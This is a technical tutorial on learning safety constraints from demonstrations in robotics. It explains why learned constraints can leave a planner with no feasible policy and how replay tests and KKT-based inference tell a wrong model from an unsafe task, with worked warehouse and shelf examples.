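# When learned constraints rule out every policy: telling a wrong model from an unsafe task

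## Learned constraints and the ways they can rule out every policy

Constraint learning from demonstrations infers the rules of a task from recordings of someone who performs it well while following them. Roboticists use it when a safety rule is hard to write down. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, gave the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whatever its chore. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, described a car merging onto a highway, where the right distance to the next vehicle depends on speed, traffic and weather.

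A robot that has learned such rules plans new tasks within them, and sometimes it finds no way to do a task without breaking at least one. The task may be unsafe, there may have been too few demonstrations, or the assumptions behind the learning may be wrong. The planner's output alone is not enough to tell which.

### Policies, costs and budgets

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state after each action, and a reward for each step. A policy, written π, gives for every state the action to take, or the probability of taking each action. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with a budget. As Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, define it, a policy is feasible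 when

$$J_{C_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,C_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i\quad\text{for every constraint } i.$$

Here $C_i(s_t,a_t)$ is the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, and $d_i$ is the budget. The agent looks for the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. If no policy stays within every budget, the planning problem is infeasible, whatever the reward, because the reward is only used to rank feasible policies.

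If costs are never negative, a budget of zero gives a hard constraint, meaning the agent must never enter a costly state. A larger budget gives a soft constraint. For example, suppose entering a restricted zone costs 1 and there is no discounting. A policy that enters the zone once in twenty runs has an expected cost of 0.05, which satisfies a budget of 0.1 but not a budget of zero. The constraints below are hard unless the text says otherwise.

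A robot that stands still usually breaks no rule, so a task can be infeasible only if standing still does not count as a solution. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) required the robot to reach its goal states as well as avoid unwanted side effects, so "no policy" means no policy that does both.

This literature also uses "cost" for the quantity the demonstrator tries to keep low, such as path length or energy. This is the negative of reward, and it appears below as "task cost".

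### From avoided behaviour to forbidden behaviour

Constraint learning reverses planning by inferring constraints from behaviour. Most methods assume that the learner knows the task cost and lacks only the constraint. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) infer that if the demonstrator completes the task at the lowest cost the constraints allow, any lower-cost trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) that completes it must violate a constraint. Their algorithm samples such trajectories, keeps those that are physically possible and satisfy the known constraints, and labels each one unsafe.

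Labelling a lower-cost trajectory unsafe implies that at least one of its states is forbidden, but doesn't identify which. If the trajectory differs from the demonstration in only one state, that state must be forbidden; otherwise several candidates remain. Chou and colleagues counted the possible forbidden regions on a grid of 25 cells where the true region was U-shaped. Before any demonstration there are $2^{25}$, or about 33.6 million. One demonstration, used only as proof that the cells it crosses are safe, cuts this to 262,144, and adding the lower-cost trajectories cuts it to 11,648. After four demonstrations, 256 regions remain using the safe cells alone, and 3 remain when the lower-cost trajectories are added. No further task can distinguish these three, because no lower-cost trajectory passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

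Later work makes the same inference with different methods. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, divide the field into two families. Constrained inverse optimal control looks for constraints under which the demonstrations satisfy the mathematical conditions for a local optimum. It needs few demonstrations but usually requires a known model of the system. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning alternates between training a policy under the current guess at the constraint and revising the guess, until the policy reproduces the demonstrations. It can handle unknown systems, but it needs more data and sometimes unsafe trial runs. Their own method makes the 2018 inference with a learned model of the system instead of a known one. It learns the model from the demonstrations, uses it to generate nearby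 behaviour with a higher reward, and treats that behaviour as infeasible.

The inference tends to forbid too much. Kim and colleagues point out that a learner with demonstrations of only one task is rewarded for forbidding whatever the expert did not do, including harmless behaviour. They address this by pooling several tasks that have different rewards but share one constraint, and considering only constraints that the experts satisfied in every task. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts the same multi-task scheme. The scheme assumes that the constraint is the same in every task.

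Constraints can also be learned without inferring that avoided behaviour is forbidden. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, assume only that the demonstrated policies are safe. They treat a policy as safe if its average behaviour is a weighted mixture of the demonstrated policies' average behaviour. This set includes the demonstrated policies themselves, so it cannot be empty in the environment where they were demonstrated. Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Inferring that avoided behaviour is forbidden lets a learner draw conclusions about behaviour nobody has demonstrated, but it can also lead the learner to rule out every policy.

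### What the learner can represent and what it assumes

Two choices, both made before any data arrive, determine what a learner can infer.

The hypothesis class, written Θ, is the set of constraints the learner can represent and choose among. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) represents a hypothesis θ as a list of numbers, such as the corners of a few boxes that together make up the forbidden region. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) uses sets of forbidden states, actions and features of the environment. The learner can never arrive at a constraint outside the class, however many demonstrations it receives.

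The demonstrator model is the learner's assumption about how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the goal and the constraints. In its sharpest form the demonstrator always takes the cheapest permitted trajectory. A looser one, which Chou and colleagues used in both papers, has the demonstrator obey every constraint and spend at most a factor of $1+\delta$ more than necessary. Only trajectories cheaper than the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$ then count as forbidden, so a generous δ leaves little to learn. Scobee and Sastry assume a noisy demonstrator instead, who produces a trajectory ξ with probability

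$$P(\xi\mid\theta)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(\theta)} & \text{if } \xi \text{ obeys } \theta,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$R(\xi)$ is the trajectory's total reward, and $Z(\theta)$ sums the numerator over all permitted trajectories so that the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks high-reward trajectories. When β is zero, the demonstrator chooses randomly among permitted trajectories, and as β grows, the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser.

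Given both choices and a set of demonstrations D, the consistent set $\Theta_D$ holds every constraint in the class that fits the demonstrations under the demonstrator model. For a demonstrator who always takes the cheapest permitted trajectory,

$$\Theta_D=\{\theta\in\Theta:\ \xi_j\in T_j(\theta)\ \text{and}\ c_j(\xi_j)\le c_j(\xi)\ \text{for all } \xi\in T_j(\theta),\ \text{for every task } j\}.$$

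$T_j(\theta)$ is the set of trajectories that complete task j and obey θ, $c_j$ is the task cost, and $\xi_j$ is the demonstration of task j. The three remaining regions in the grid experiment are a consistent set.

A cautious robot may not want to bet on one member of the consistent set. If $S(\theta)$ is the set of states that θ marks as safe, the guaranteed-safe set is the part on which all members agree:

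$$G=\bigcap_{\theta\in\Theta_D}S(\theta).$$

The 2019 paper by Chou and colleagues gives a practical test for whether a state belongs to G, the set of guaranteed safe states. The learner adds the requirement that the state be unsafe to the learning problem and solves it again. If no constraint then fits, the state is guaranteed safe. A robust plan is a policy that satisfies every constraint the learner still considers plausible. For hard constraints on states, this means a policy that never leaves G.

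Chou and colleagues prove that G lies inside the true safe region when the hypothesis class is rich enough to contain the true constraint. If the class allows too few boxes to build the true forbidden region, this guarantee does not hold. They add that the demonstrations alone can never certify that there are enough boxes, because part of the true constraint may not have affected any demonstration. Kim and colleagues also assume that the true constraint belongs to their class. If the true constraint is outside the class, or the demonstrator does not behave as the demonstrator model predicts, the model is misspecified.

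### Strict and tolerant inference

Methods also differ in what they do with a demonstration that breaks a candidate constraint. Strict inference rejects the candidate. In the formula of Scobee and Sastry a forbidden trajectory has probability zero, so one offending demonstration brings the likelihood of the whole data set to zero. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) spells out the consequence: such a constraint set does worse than no constraints at all. Among the candidates that survive, the best is the one with the smallest $Z(\theta)$. It removes as much attractive behaviour as possible from the demonstrator's options while sparing everything the demonstrator did:

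$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta\in\Theta}Z(\theta)\quad\text{subject to every demonstration obeying } \theta.$$

Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their learner can find a rule only if every demonstration respects it perfectly, so a single careless run can keep a real constraint out of the result.

Tolerant inference lets a demonstration violate the learned constraint at a penalty or with some probability. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) begin by asking whether a driver may break the speed limit in an emergency. They learn a penalty for each kind of step and subtract it from the ordinary reward. In their grid-world tests, a straight move reduces the total reward by 4 and breaking a constraint reduces it by 50, so crossing one forbidden cell becomes the better choice once the detour takes about 13 extra moves.

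A planner that uses only penalties always returns some policy, because it forbids nothing outright. If the learned rules conflict, it returns a policy with a high total penalty and never reports infeasibility. Only a pipeline that turns learned rules into hard limits at some stage can produce an infeasible result.

When demonstrations are not quite optimal, the constraint-recovery problem in the 2019 paper by Chou and colleagues may have no solution. Their repair, a common one, lets the solver disregard some of the trajectories it had labelled unsafe, but as few as possible. This relaxes the demonstrator model's assumption that every better-scoring alternative was forbidden. It does not relax the learned constraint, which the demonstrations must still obey.

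### Three ways to end up with no policy

$\Pi(\theta)$ denotes the set of policies that complete the new task and satisfy θ. The definitions above imply that a learner can be left with no policy at three different points. A modified version of the navigation problem from Zhang et al. (2020) illustrates each one. A robot has to switch something off in the far corner of a building. It can either cross a carpet and dirty it, or go through a room where it has to move a box and open an inner door.

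The consistent set may be empty, $\Theta_D=\varnothing$. Suppose that one demonstrator walks across the carpet, another takes a longer route only to avoid it, and the hypothesis class allows only "carpet always permitted" and "carpet never permitted". Neither hypothesis fits both demonstrations, so the learner fails before any planning begins, regardless of the new task. The definition of G also fails, because when no constraints remain, every state passes both the test for being guaranteed safe and the matching test for being guaranteed unsafe. Software that runs these tests without first checking that some constraint fits the demonstrations will return meaningless answers.

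The learner may also settle on one constraint $\hat\theta$ that leaves no policy for the task, $\Pi(\hat\theta)=\varnothing$. If both the carpet and the inner door are off limits, the robot cannot reach the switch. If those really are the owner's rules, the robot should report that it cannot achieve the goal safely, as Zhang and colleagues have it do. But $\hat\theta$ may be only one of many constraints that fit, picked because it forbids the most, and another member of the consistent set may allow a route to the switch.

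It can also happen that each plausible constraint leaves a policy and no policy satisfies them all:

$$\Pi(\theta)\neq\varnothing\ \text{for every}\ \theta\in\Theta_D,\qquad\text{but}\qquad\bigcap_{\theta\in\Theta_D}\Pi(\theta)=\varnothing.$$

Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of the carpet and the inner door is off limits, but not which one. There is a permitted route in either case, but no single route is permitted in both, so there is no robust plan. In the original problem, the robot knows less. It is unsure about the carpet, the boxes and the doors, and some combinations of rules would leave no route at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish "no safe policy found yet" from "no safe policy exists". The second holds only if planning still fails when the robot treats every doubtful item as permitted.

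The definitions imply that more demonstrations affect these situations differently. Another demonstration can remove constraints from the consistent set but never add any. This helps when there is no robust plan, because a plan then has to satisfy fewer constraints at once. An empty consistent set stays empty whatever the robot sees next, unless someone widens the hypothesis class, loosens the demonstrator model or discards a demonstration. Under Scobee and Sastry's noisy demonstrator model with a finite β, for example, the hypothesis "no constraints" gives every physically possible trajectory some probability, so the consistent set is never empty if the class includes that hypothesis.

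### The three doors

The following invented example combines these ideas, using numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. To get from one warehouse hall to another, a robot must go through door A, B or C. It has watched a person make the trip twice.

| | Task cost of A | Task cost of B | Task cost of C | Door the demonstrator took | Where the forklift stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 10 | 12 | 16 | C | A |
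| Task 2 | 16 | 12 | 10 | A | C |

In the robot's hypothesis class, each door is either always open or always forbidden, so the three doors give eight hypotheses. The demonstrator model is the sharp one, in which the person takes the lowest-cost permitted door.

In task 1, the person chose door C at a cost of 16, although A would have cost 10 and B 12. Under the demonstrator model, A and B must therefore be forbidden, and C must be open because the person used it. In task 2, the person chose A at a cost of 16 over C at 10 and B at 12, so B and C must be forbidden and A must be open. Taken separately, each task is consistent with exactly one of the eight hypotheses.

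The robot now merges the two results by combining their prohibitions, A and B from task 1 and B and C from task 2, so all three doors are prohibited. For its next trip, the planner reports that the problem is infeasible, regardless of the doors' costs that day.

The real rule is that door B is closed and nobody may use a door while a forklift is in it. The forklift was at A during task 1 and at C during task 2. Both times the person obeyed the rule and took the best door still allowed, so the demonstrator model is correct and the demonstrations contain no mistakes. The error is in the hypothesis class, which cannot represent a door that is closed on some days and open on others. Liu and colleagues' merging car has the same problem, because a fixed minimum distance cannot represent one that changes with the weather. With only one forklift in the building, at least one of A and C is always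 free, so the planner is wrong to report that the trip is impossible.

This appears to be a case of a single learned constraint that leaves no policy, though a robot that had fitted both tasks jointly would have found its consistent set empty instead. The robot has no information about the forklift rule. It has two clean demonstrations, each of which allowed only one inference, and a planner that reports no solution. The planner would report the same result if all three doors really were closed, so that result alone doesn't show whether the learned constraint is wrong.

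## Checking whether the demonstrations satisfy the learned constraints

In the warehouse, a person twice got from one hall to the other without breaking a rule. If nothing else has changed and the robot's planner reports that the same trip is impossible, at least one of the learned constraints must be wrong. The robot can find this out by checking the constraints against the recordings they came from, which it has not yet done.

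### What a completed task proves

Let θ* be the true constraint and $\hat\theta$ the learned one. If a demonstrator completed a task without violating θ*, then θ* permits at least one way of doing it. If $\hat\theta$ permits no way of doing the same task under the same conditions, then $\hat\theta$ cannot be θ*. One safe demonstration is enough to show this if the task is deterministic.

The argument shows that the learned constraint is wrong but not how the learner arrived at it. The usual reasons for expecting a demonstrated task to stay feasible are these four premises:

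- The demonstrator was safe, meaning that the recorded behaviour obeyed the true constraint.
- The environment is unchanged, including the task, the dynamics and what the robot's body can do.
- The hypothesis class contains the true constraint.
- The inference was correct, meaning that the learner returned a constraint that fits the demonstrations and the planner uses that constraint and no other.

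If a demonstrated task turns out to be infeasible, at least one of these premises is false. Under strict inference, a gap in the hypothesis class cannot make a demonstrated task infeasible by itself. This includes the gap in the warehouse, where the class could not represent the forklift rule.

### Why strict inference keeps demonstrated tasks feasible

Suppose the constraints are hard and the dynamics deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. By the definition of the consistent set, every θ in $\Theta_D$ permits the demonstration $\xi_j$ of every task j. Let $\pi_j$ be the policy that starts where the demonstrator started and repeats the same actions. (If the demonstrator passed through a state twice and acted differently each time, the policy also needs to count steps.) Under deterministic dynamics $\pi_j$ reproduces $\xi_j$ exactly, so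 it completes the task and obeys θ. This holds for every θ in the set at once:

$$\pi_j\in\bigcap_{\theta\in\Theta_D}\Pi_j(\theta)\qquad\text{whenever }\Theta_D\neq\varnothing,$$

where $\Pi_j(\theta)$ is $\Pi(\theta)$ for task j. A demonstrated task therefore has a robust plan as well as a policy for each plausible constraint.

The proof assumes that the environment is unchanged and the inference is correct. It doesn't use the true constraint θ*, so it holds even if the class omits θ* or the demonstrator broke the rules. If the demonstrator walked through a closed door, for example, a strict learner infers that the door is open. So when the class omits the true constraint, either the consistent set is empty or the omission goes undetected on demonstrated tasks.

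If the learner returned a constraint but a demonstrated task is infeasible, only a few explanations are possible under these definitions. The learner may have used tolerant inference, and a later stage may have turned its penalties into prohibitions. Someone may have merged constraints learned separately, as in the warehouse. An engineer may have added a constraint, such as a half-metre safety margin in a corridor where the demonstrator passed 40 centimetres from the wall. Or the dynamics may have changed, for example because the robot is wider than the person it watched.

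### New tasks

The proof does not apply to a new task, because no demonstration shows that a permitted route exists. In an extreme case described by Scobee and Sastry, the hypothesis class contains every possible set of state-action pairs, so the constraint that best fits the data always forbids everything the demonstrator did not do. This constraint leaves every demonstrated task feasible but rules out any task that requires a state-action pair the demonstrator never used.

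To avoid this, their algorithm adds one forbidden state, action or feature at a time and stops when the next one would barely improve the fit. It can still forbid too much. In their simulations, with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the learned constraints could closely reproduce the demonstrated behaviour even though many were false. From recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, the algorithm inferred the obstacle and three spurious constraints. Because the inference is strict, none of these can conflict with a recorded walk.

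A result from the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues shows the same problem. A simulated walking robot had to keep its horizontal position above −3. From one demonstration, their method estimated the limit at −2.05. The optimisation required the demonstration to satisfy the estimated limit, so the demonstrated task stayed feasible. But the estimate rules out the safe positions between −3 and −2.05, so a planner would report any task with its goal there as infeasible.

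In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) learned constraints from a simulated ant-like robot and transferred them to two other agents, a simple point robot with a different reward and an ant with two disabled legs. A comparison method based on imitation learning matched the expert on the original task. With the new agents, it violated no constraints but earned less reward than an agent that ignored constraints. Anwar and colleagues concluded that the method had forbidden too many state-action pairs.

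Some definitions of safety make this hard to avoid. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe a learnable function that gives the probability that an action is safe, where "safe" means within the distribution of the expert's demonstrations. Under that definition, unfamiliar behaviour counts as unsafe even if it would do no harm.

### The replay test

The replay test checks whether the demonstrations satisfy the learned constraints. For hard constraints it has four steps:

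1. Take the constraints in the form the planner uses, after any merging, added safety margins or conversion of scores into prohibitions.
2. Check every recorded state and action against them, and note the demonstration, the step and the constraint involved in each violation.
3. If there are violations, repeat the check on the constraints as they stood before each stage of processing, to find the stage at which the demonstrations began to fail.
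4. If there are none, give the planner a demonstrated task with the demonstration as its starting solution. If it still reports infeasibility, the fault lies in the task definition, the dynamics or the planner.

The first three steps need no planning, only the recordings and the constraints. In the warehouse they give the following results.

| Constraints under test | Task 1, where the person used door C | Task 2, where the person used door A |
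|---|---|---|
| Learned from task 1: A and B forbidden | Pass | Violation at A |
| Learned from task 2: B and C forbidden | Violation at C | Pass |
| Merged: A, B and C forbidden | Violation at C | Violation at A |

Both demonstrations violate the merged constraints. Each demonstration satisfies the constraints learned from its own task but violates those learned from the other, so the conflict existed before the merge. A robot that tested each set of constraints only on the data it was learned from would have found no violations.

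If the person was safe on both trips, neither A nor C can be permanently closed. The prohibition on B passes only because the person never used B, so the test has not confirmed it. The test also doesn't reveal the forklift rule, so a robot that simply deleted the prohibitions on A and C would have a route again but might drive into the forklift.

The test can only detect constraints that forbid too much, and only where a demonstrator has been, so a learner that forbids nothing always passes. A demonstration can also violate a correct constraint because the demonstrator made a mistake. A failure therefore shows that the constraint conflicts with the assumption of a safe demonstrator, but not which of them is wrong.

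### Random outcomes and cost budgets

When outcomes are random, recordings that obey a constraint don't prove that any policy does. Suppose the only route to a goal runs along a wet ledge beside a pit, and each crossing carries a 5% chance of falling in. The probability that twenty crossings in a row succeed is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If they do, all twenty recordings obey the rule "never enter the pit", and the replay test finds no violation. But no policy can reach the goal and satisfy that rule with certainty, so the demonstrated task is infeasible even under strict inference.

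The choice of recordings can hide such risks. For random dynamics, Scobee and Sastry assume the data exclude runs that ended in a forbidden situation. If an action has probability p of leading to a state with no permitted action, they set that outcome's probability to zero and divide the probabilities of the other outcomes by 1 − p. They note that the adjusted probabilities describe the recorded behaviour, not the real system. A planner that uses the real probabilities may therefore find no policy for a task even when every recording satisfies the constraints.

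Cost budgets need a different test because they limit a policy's average cost, so a single run over budget doesn't show that the policy exceeds it. The replay test has to estimate the demonstrator's average cost and compare it with the budget, allowing for the sampling error from a limited number of runs.

Suppose again that entering a restricted zone costs 1, that this happens at most once per run, and that there is no discounting. The average cost is then the probability p of entering the zone. If 20 independent runs contain no violation, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

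$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14.$$

This is too weak to confirm that the demonstrator kept to a budget of 0.1. Confirming that at the same level of confidence takes 29 runs without a violation. A budget of 0.05 takes 59, and a budget of 0.01 takes 299. At the 5% level, concluding that the demonstrator exceeded a budget of 0.1 takes at least five violations in 20 runs. With a true rate of 0.1, four or more violations happen about 13% of the time, and five or more about 4%.

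These figures apply to one constraint and one demonstrator. Lindner and colleagues give a more general bound for their own method, which estimates averages from recordings. To keep every policy in the learned set within ε of its budgets, with probability at least 1 − δ, they require

$$n_{\text{traj}}>\frac{m\,\log(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

recordings of each demonstrated policy, where m is the number of features that describe behaviour, n the number of constraints, k the number of demonstrated policies and γ the discount factor. With illustrative values of 4 features, 2 constraints, 10 policies, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 12,000 recordings per policy. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer may do in practice, but a handful of clean runs is weak evidence about a small budget.

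### Networks that reject their own demonstrations

The replay test is most useful for methods that represent the constraint as a neural network, because many of them encourage the demonstrations to pass without requiring it. The maximum-likelihood derivation in Liu and colleagues' survey assumes that every demonstration is permitted. Anwar and colleagues replace the derivation's yes-or-no test of whether a trajectory is permitted with a network $\zeta_\theta$ that gives each state-action pair a score between 0 and 1. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same kind of replacement.

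A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps. Training changes the network in the direction

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\xi_i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\xi)\big].$$

The sum on the left raises the scores of the N demonstrations, while the expectation on the right lowers the scores of whatever the current policy $\pi_\theta$ does. As the policy improves, it visits more of the demonstrator's states, where the two terms push in opposite directions.

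Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, argue that this conflict slows training and can lead the network to classify safe demonstrated states as infeasible. They observed this misclassification in a simulated task in which a robot arm had to reach a target around an irregular obstacle. After training on four safe demonstrations, Anwar and colleagues' method marked some of the demonstrated states as forbidden, even though the network can represent a wide range of shapes. A planner that treated these labels as hard limits could find the demonstrated task infeasible.

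Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, describe two related problems. In "constraint forgetting", a policy that has learned to avoid a forbidden region produces no more data there, so later updates can mark the region as safe again. In the other, a badly trained policy leads the learner to add needless constraints, which make the next policy worse.

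Even a well-trained network can make every policy infeasible if the planner's budget is too small. Anwar and colleagues note that a budget of zero would leave their planning problem with no feasible policy, because the network's scores never quite reach 1 and every action, including the demonstrator's, therefore has a small positive cost. They use a very small positive budget. The budget is harder to choose for long tasks, because 200 steps with a score of 0.99 each give a trajectory score of only $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13.

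Both papers by Peng and Billard use positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier from examples known to be positive and others of unknown status. The positive examples are the demonstrated states, which are treated as safe. The unlabeled examples come from trajectories that earn more reward than the demonstrations and so probably break a rule somewhere. The memory-replay version trains a network to tell the two groups apart, then lowers the score a state needs to count as safe. This makes it easier for demonstrated states to pass but does not guarantee that they all do. For example, if the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.3, a demonstrated state that scores 0.25 still fails.

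Peng and Billard's two-step version selects forbidden examples more carefully. It first picks out the unlabelled states that lie far from every demonstrated state, then trains the classifier on these and the demonstrations. This largely prevents the network from receiving opposite labels for the same state. Peng and Billard say the method will not mistakenly classify demonstrations as infeasible.

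The learned constraint accepted the demonstrations but was inaccurate elsewhere. In a three-dimensional reaching task, the version that learned its policy by reinforcement learning identified 94% of the truly forbidden region, but only 48% of the region it marked as forbidden was actually forbidden. The replay test cannot detect when safe regions are marked as forbidden, and these errors can make a new task infeasible.

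The 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues has one version of each type. When the form of the constraint is known, every demonstration must satisfy it. When a network represents the constraint, violations by the demonstrations only add a penalty to the training loss, and other terms in the loss work against that penalty. One discourages strongly negative constraint values on demonstrated data, which keeps these states close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Another raises the average constraint value along simulated trajectories that start from demonstrated states and earn more reward than the expert. If the constraint depends only on the state, the penalty pushes those starting states towards "safe" while the trajectory term pushes them towards "unsafe". The loss doesn't determine which term prevails, so the network version still needs a replay test.

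### Methods that make the demonstrations feasible by construction

Other methods, such as the strict algorithm of Scobee and Sastry, can fail the test only if something goes wrong in the software or at a later stage. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) lets groups of demonstrators weigh several objectives differently but is equally strict about violations. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) relaxes the requirement that demonstrations be optimal but still requires them to satisfy the learned constraint.

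The multi-task scheme in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* gets a similar result for costs. It requires a policy's cost under every candidate constraint to be no higher than the expert's. The expert's own cost equals this limit, so the demonstrated task has a feasible policy whatever the candidates are. A new task has no expert whose cost could set the limit.

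Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) is the method of Lindner and colleagues, whose safe set consists of mixtures of the demonstrated policies. The mixing applies to each policy's expected discounted total of certain features, such as speed or leaving the road. If the costs are linear in these features, a mixture of two policies has the corresponding mixture of their costs:

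$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}})=\lambda J(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J(\pi_2)\le d,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1,$$

whenever both policies keep within the budget d. So if the demonstrated policies are safe, every policy in the set is safe. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set has this guarantee without further assumptions.

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL at a simulated four-way intersection. When the safe set was small, the optimiser sometimes failed to find any policy in it, and the car fell back on a default controller that stopped before the intersection. They think the optimiser probably failed because it relies heavily on random exploration. If the environment is the same as in the demonstrations, the safe set contains at least the demonstrated policies, so it is not empty even when the optimiser finds nothing. In a changed environment, the same policies can produce different totals, so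 the set may not contain them and could be empty.

A replay test of CoCoRL also needs some tolerance. To avoid numerical problems, the software adds demonstrations to the set one at a time and stops when all the remaining ones are within a small distance of it. Some demonstrations may therefore lie slightly outside the final set.

By construction, all these methods make every demonstrated task feasible whether or not the model is right, so that feasibility is no evidence for the model. Lindner and colleagues say a main limitation of CoCoRL is that it assumes the demonstrations are safe. If every recorded driver had exceeded the speed limit, every policy in the safe set would exceed it on average too. The demonstrations would still pass the replay test, and each demonstrated route would still have a feasible policy.

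## Checking whether any constraint in the hypothesis class fits the demonstrations

The replay test checks whether the demonstrations obey one learned constraint. If they don't, another constraint from the same hypothesis class might still fit them. A stronger check searches the whole class for a constraint under which every demonstration is both safe and optimal. If a solver proves that there is none, the consistent set $\Theta_D$ is empty, and choosing another constraint from the class cannot help.

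### Searching for a constraint that fits

Planning starts from a constraint and looks for a trajectory. The inverse problem starts from trajectories and looks for a constraint. In their 2019 paper, Chou and colleagues set it up as a feasibility problem, which has requirements to meet but nothing to minimise:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{find }\theta\in\Theta\ \text{ such that}\quad & x\in S(\theta)\ \text{ for every state } x \text{ on every demonstration } \xi_j,\\ & x\notin S(\theta)\ \text{ for at least one state } x \text{ on every cheaper trajectory } \xi'_k.\end{aligned}$$

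The requirement on the demonstrations repeats the replay test. The requirement on the lower-cost trajectories expresses the demonstrator model's assumption that the demonstrator would have taken a lower-cost way of doing the task if one had been permitted.

Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling to find trajectories that cost less than the demonstration. The algorithm starts from one such trajectory, picks a random direction, moves a random distance that keeps the cost below the demonstration's, and repeats. It varies the control inputs and runs them through a simulator, so it doesn't need the equations of motion. When the cost is a sum along the path, the algorithm also looks for lower-cost replacements for short segments. A short segment has fewer states that could be the forbidden one, so it gives more precise information about the constraint. In their two-dimensional experiments,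 Chou and colleagues drew 100,000 lower-cost trajectories for each segment and kept 50.

Each sampled trajectory adds a requirement, so a finite sample imposes only some of the demonstrator model's requirements. If no constraint fits the sample, none would fit the full set of trajectories that do better on the task objective than the demonstrations, but further sampling could still rule out a constraint that does fit.

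In an invented example, a person places crates on a long shelf, each as close to the requested position as the rules allow. The hypothesis class contains every rule that forbids one continuous stretch of shelf. When asked to put a crate at 1.5 metres, the person puts it at 2 metres. Every position between 1 and 2 metres would have been closer, so the rule must forbid all of them but permit 2 metres. The forbidden stretch therefore begins at 1 metre or earlier and ends exactly at 2.

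### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

The sampling method needs a known task cost and a demonstrator who comes close to the best possible trajectory. In their paper on locally optimal demonstrations, Chou and colleagues assume less: no small permitted change to the demonstration would have lowered its cost. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard tool of optimisation theory, turn this assumption into equations. If the unknown constraint has the form $g_i(\xi,\theta)\le 0$, there must be numbers $\lambda_i$, known as multipliers, for which

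$$g_i(\xi_j,\theta)\le 0,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_i\,g_i(\xi_j,\theta)=0,\qquad \nabla c_j(\xi_j)+\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla g_i(\xi_j,\theta)=0.$$

Known constraints and the dynamics add similar terms, omitted here. Each condition has a plain meaning:

- The inequality on $g_i$ requires the demonstration to be safe.
- The multiplier $\lambda_i$ measures how hard constraint i pushes back against the demonstrator's wish to lower the cost. It cannot be negative, because a constraint can block a move but cannot pull the demonstrator towards itself.
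- The product condition (complementary slackness) allows a constraint to push only if the demonstration touches its boundary.
- The gradient condition (stationarity) requires the pushes to cancel the slope of the cost exactly, so that no small permitted move is an improvement.

The solver looks for θ and the multipliers together and needs no sampled trajectories.

On the shelf, let the cost be the squared distance from the requested position, $(x-1.5)^2$. At x = 2 its slope is 1, so moving the crate left would lower the cost, and a constraint must prevent this. If the forbidden stretch ends at b, a crate to its right must satisfy $b-x\le 0$, and the gradient condition becomes $1-\lambda=0$. The multiplier λ is therefore positive, so the crate must touch the boundary and b = 2. The conditions don't determine where the stretch begins, so a forbidden stretch one millimetre wide would explain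 the placement as well as one a metre wide.

Chou and colleagues describe the same effect in two dimensions. A demonstrator detours around a box-shaped obstacle. If the learner assumes the detour is only locally optimal, a line with no thickness can explain it, so the learner cannot guarantee that any region is safe or unsafe. They prove that assuming local optimality never lets the learner identify more states as unsafe than assuming global optimality does, provided the learner has every trajectory with a better objective value than the demonstration. In practice the learner never has all of these trajectories, and on systems with complicated dynamics their KKT method learned more than the sampling method.

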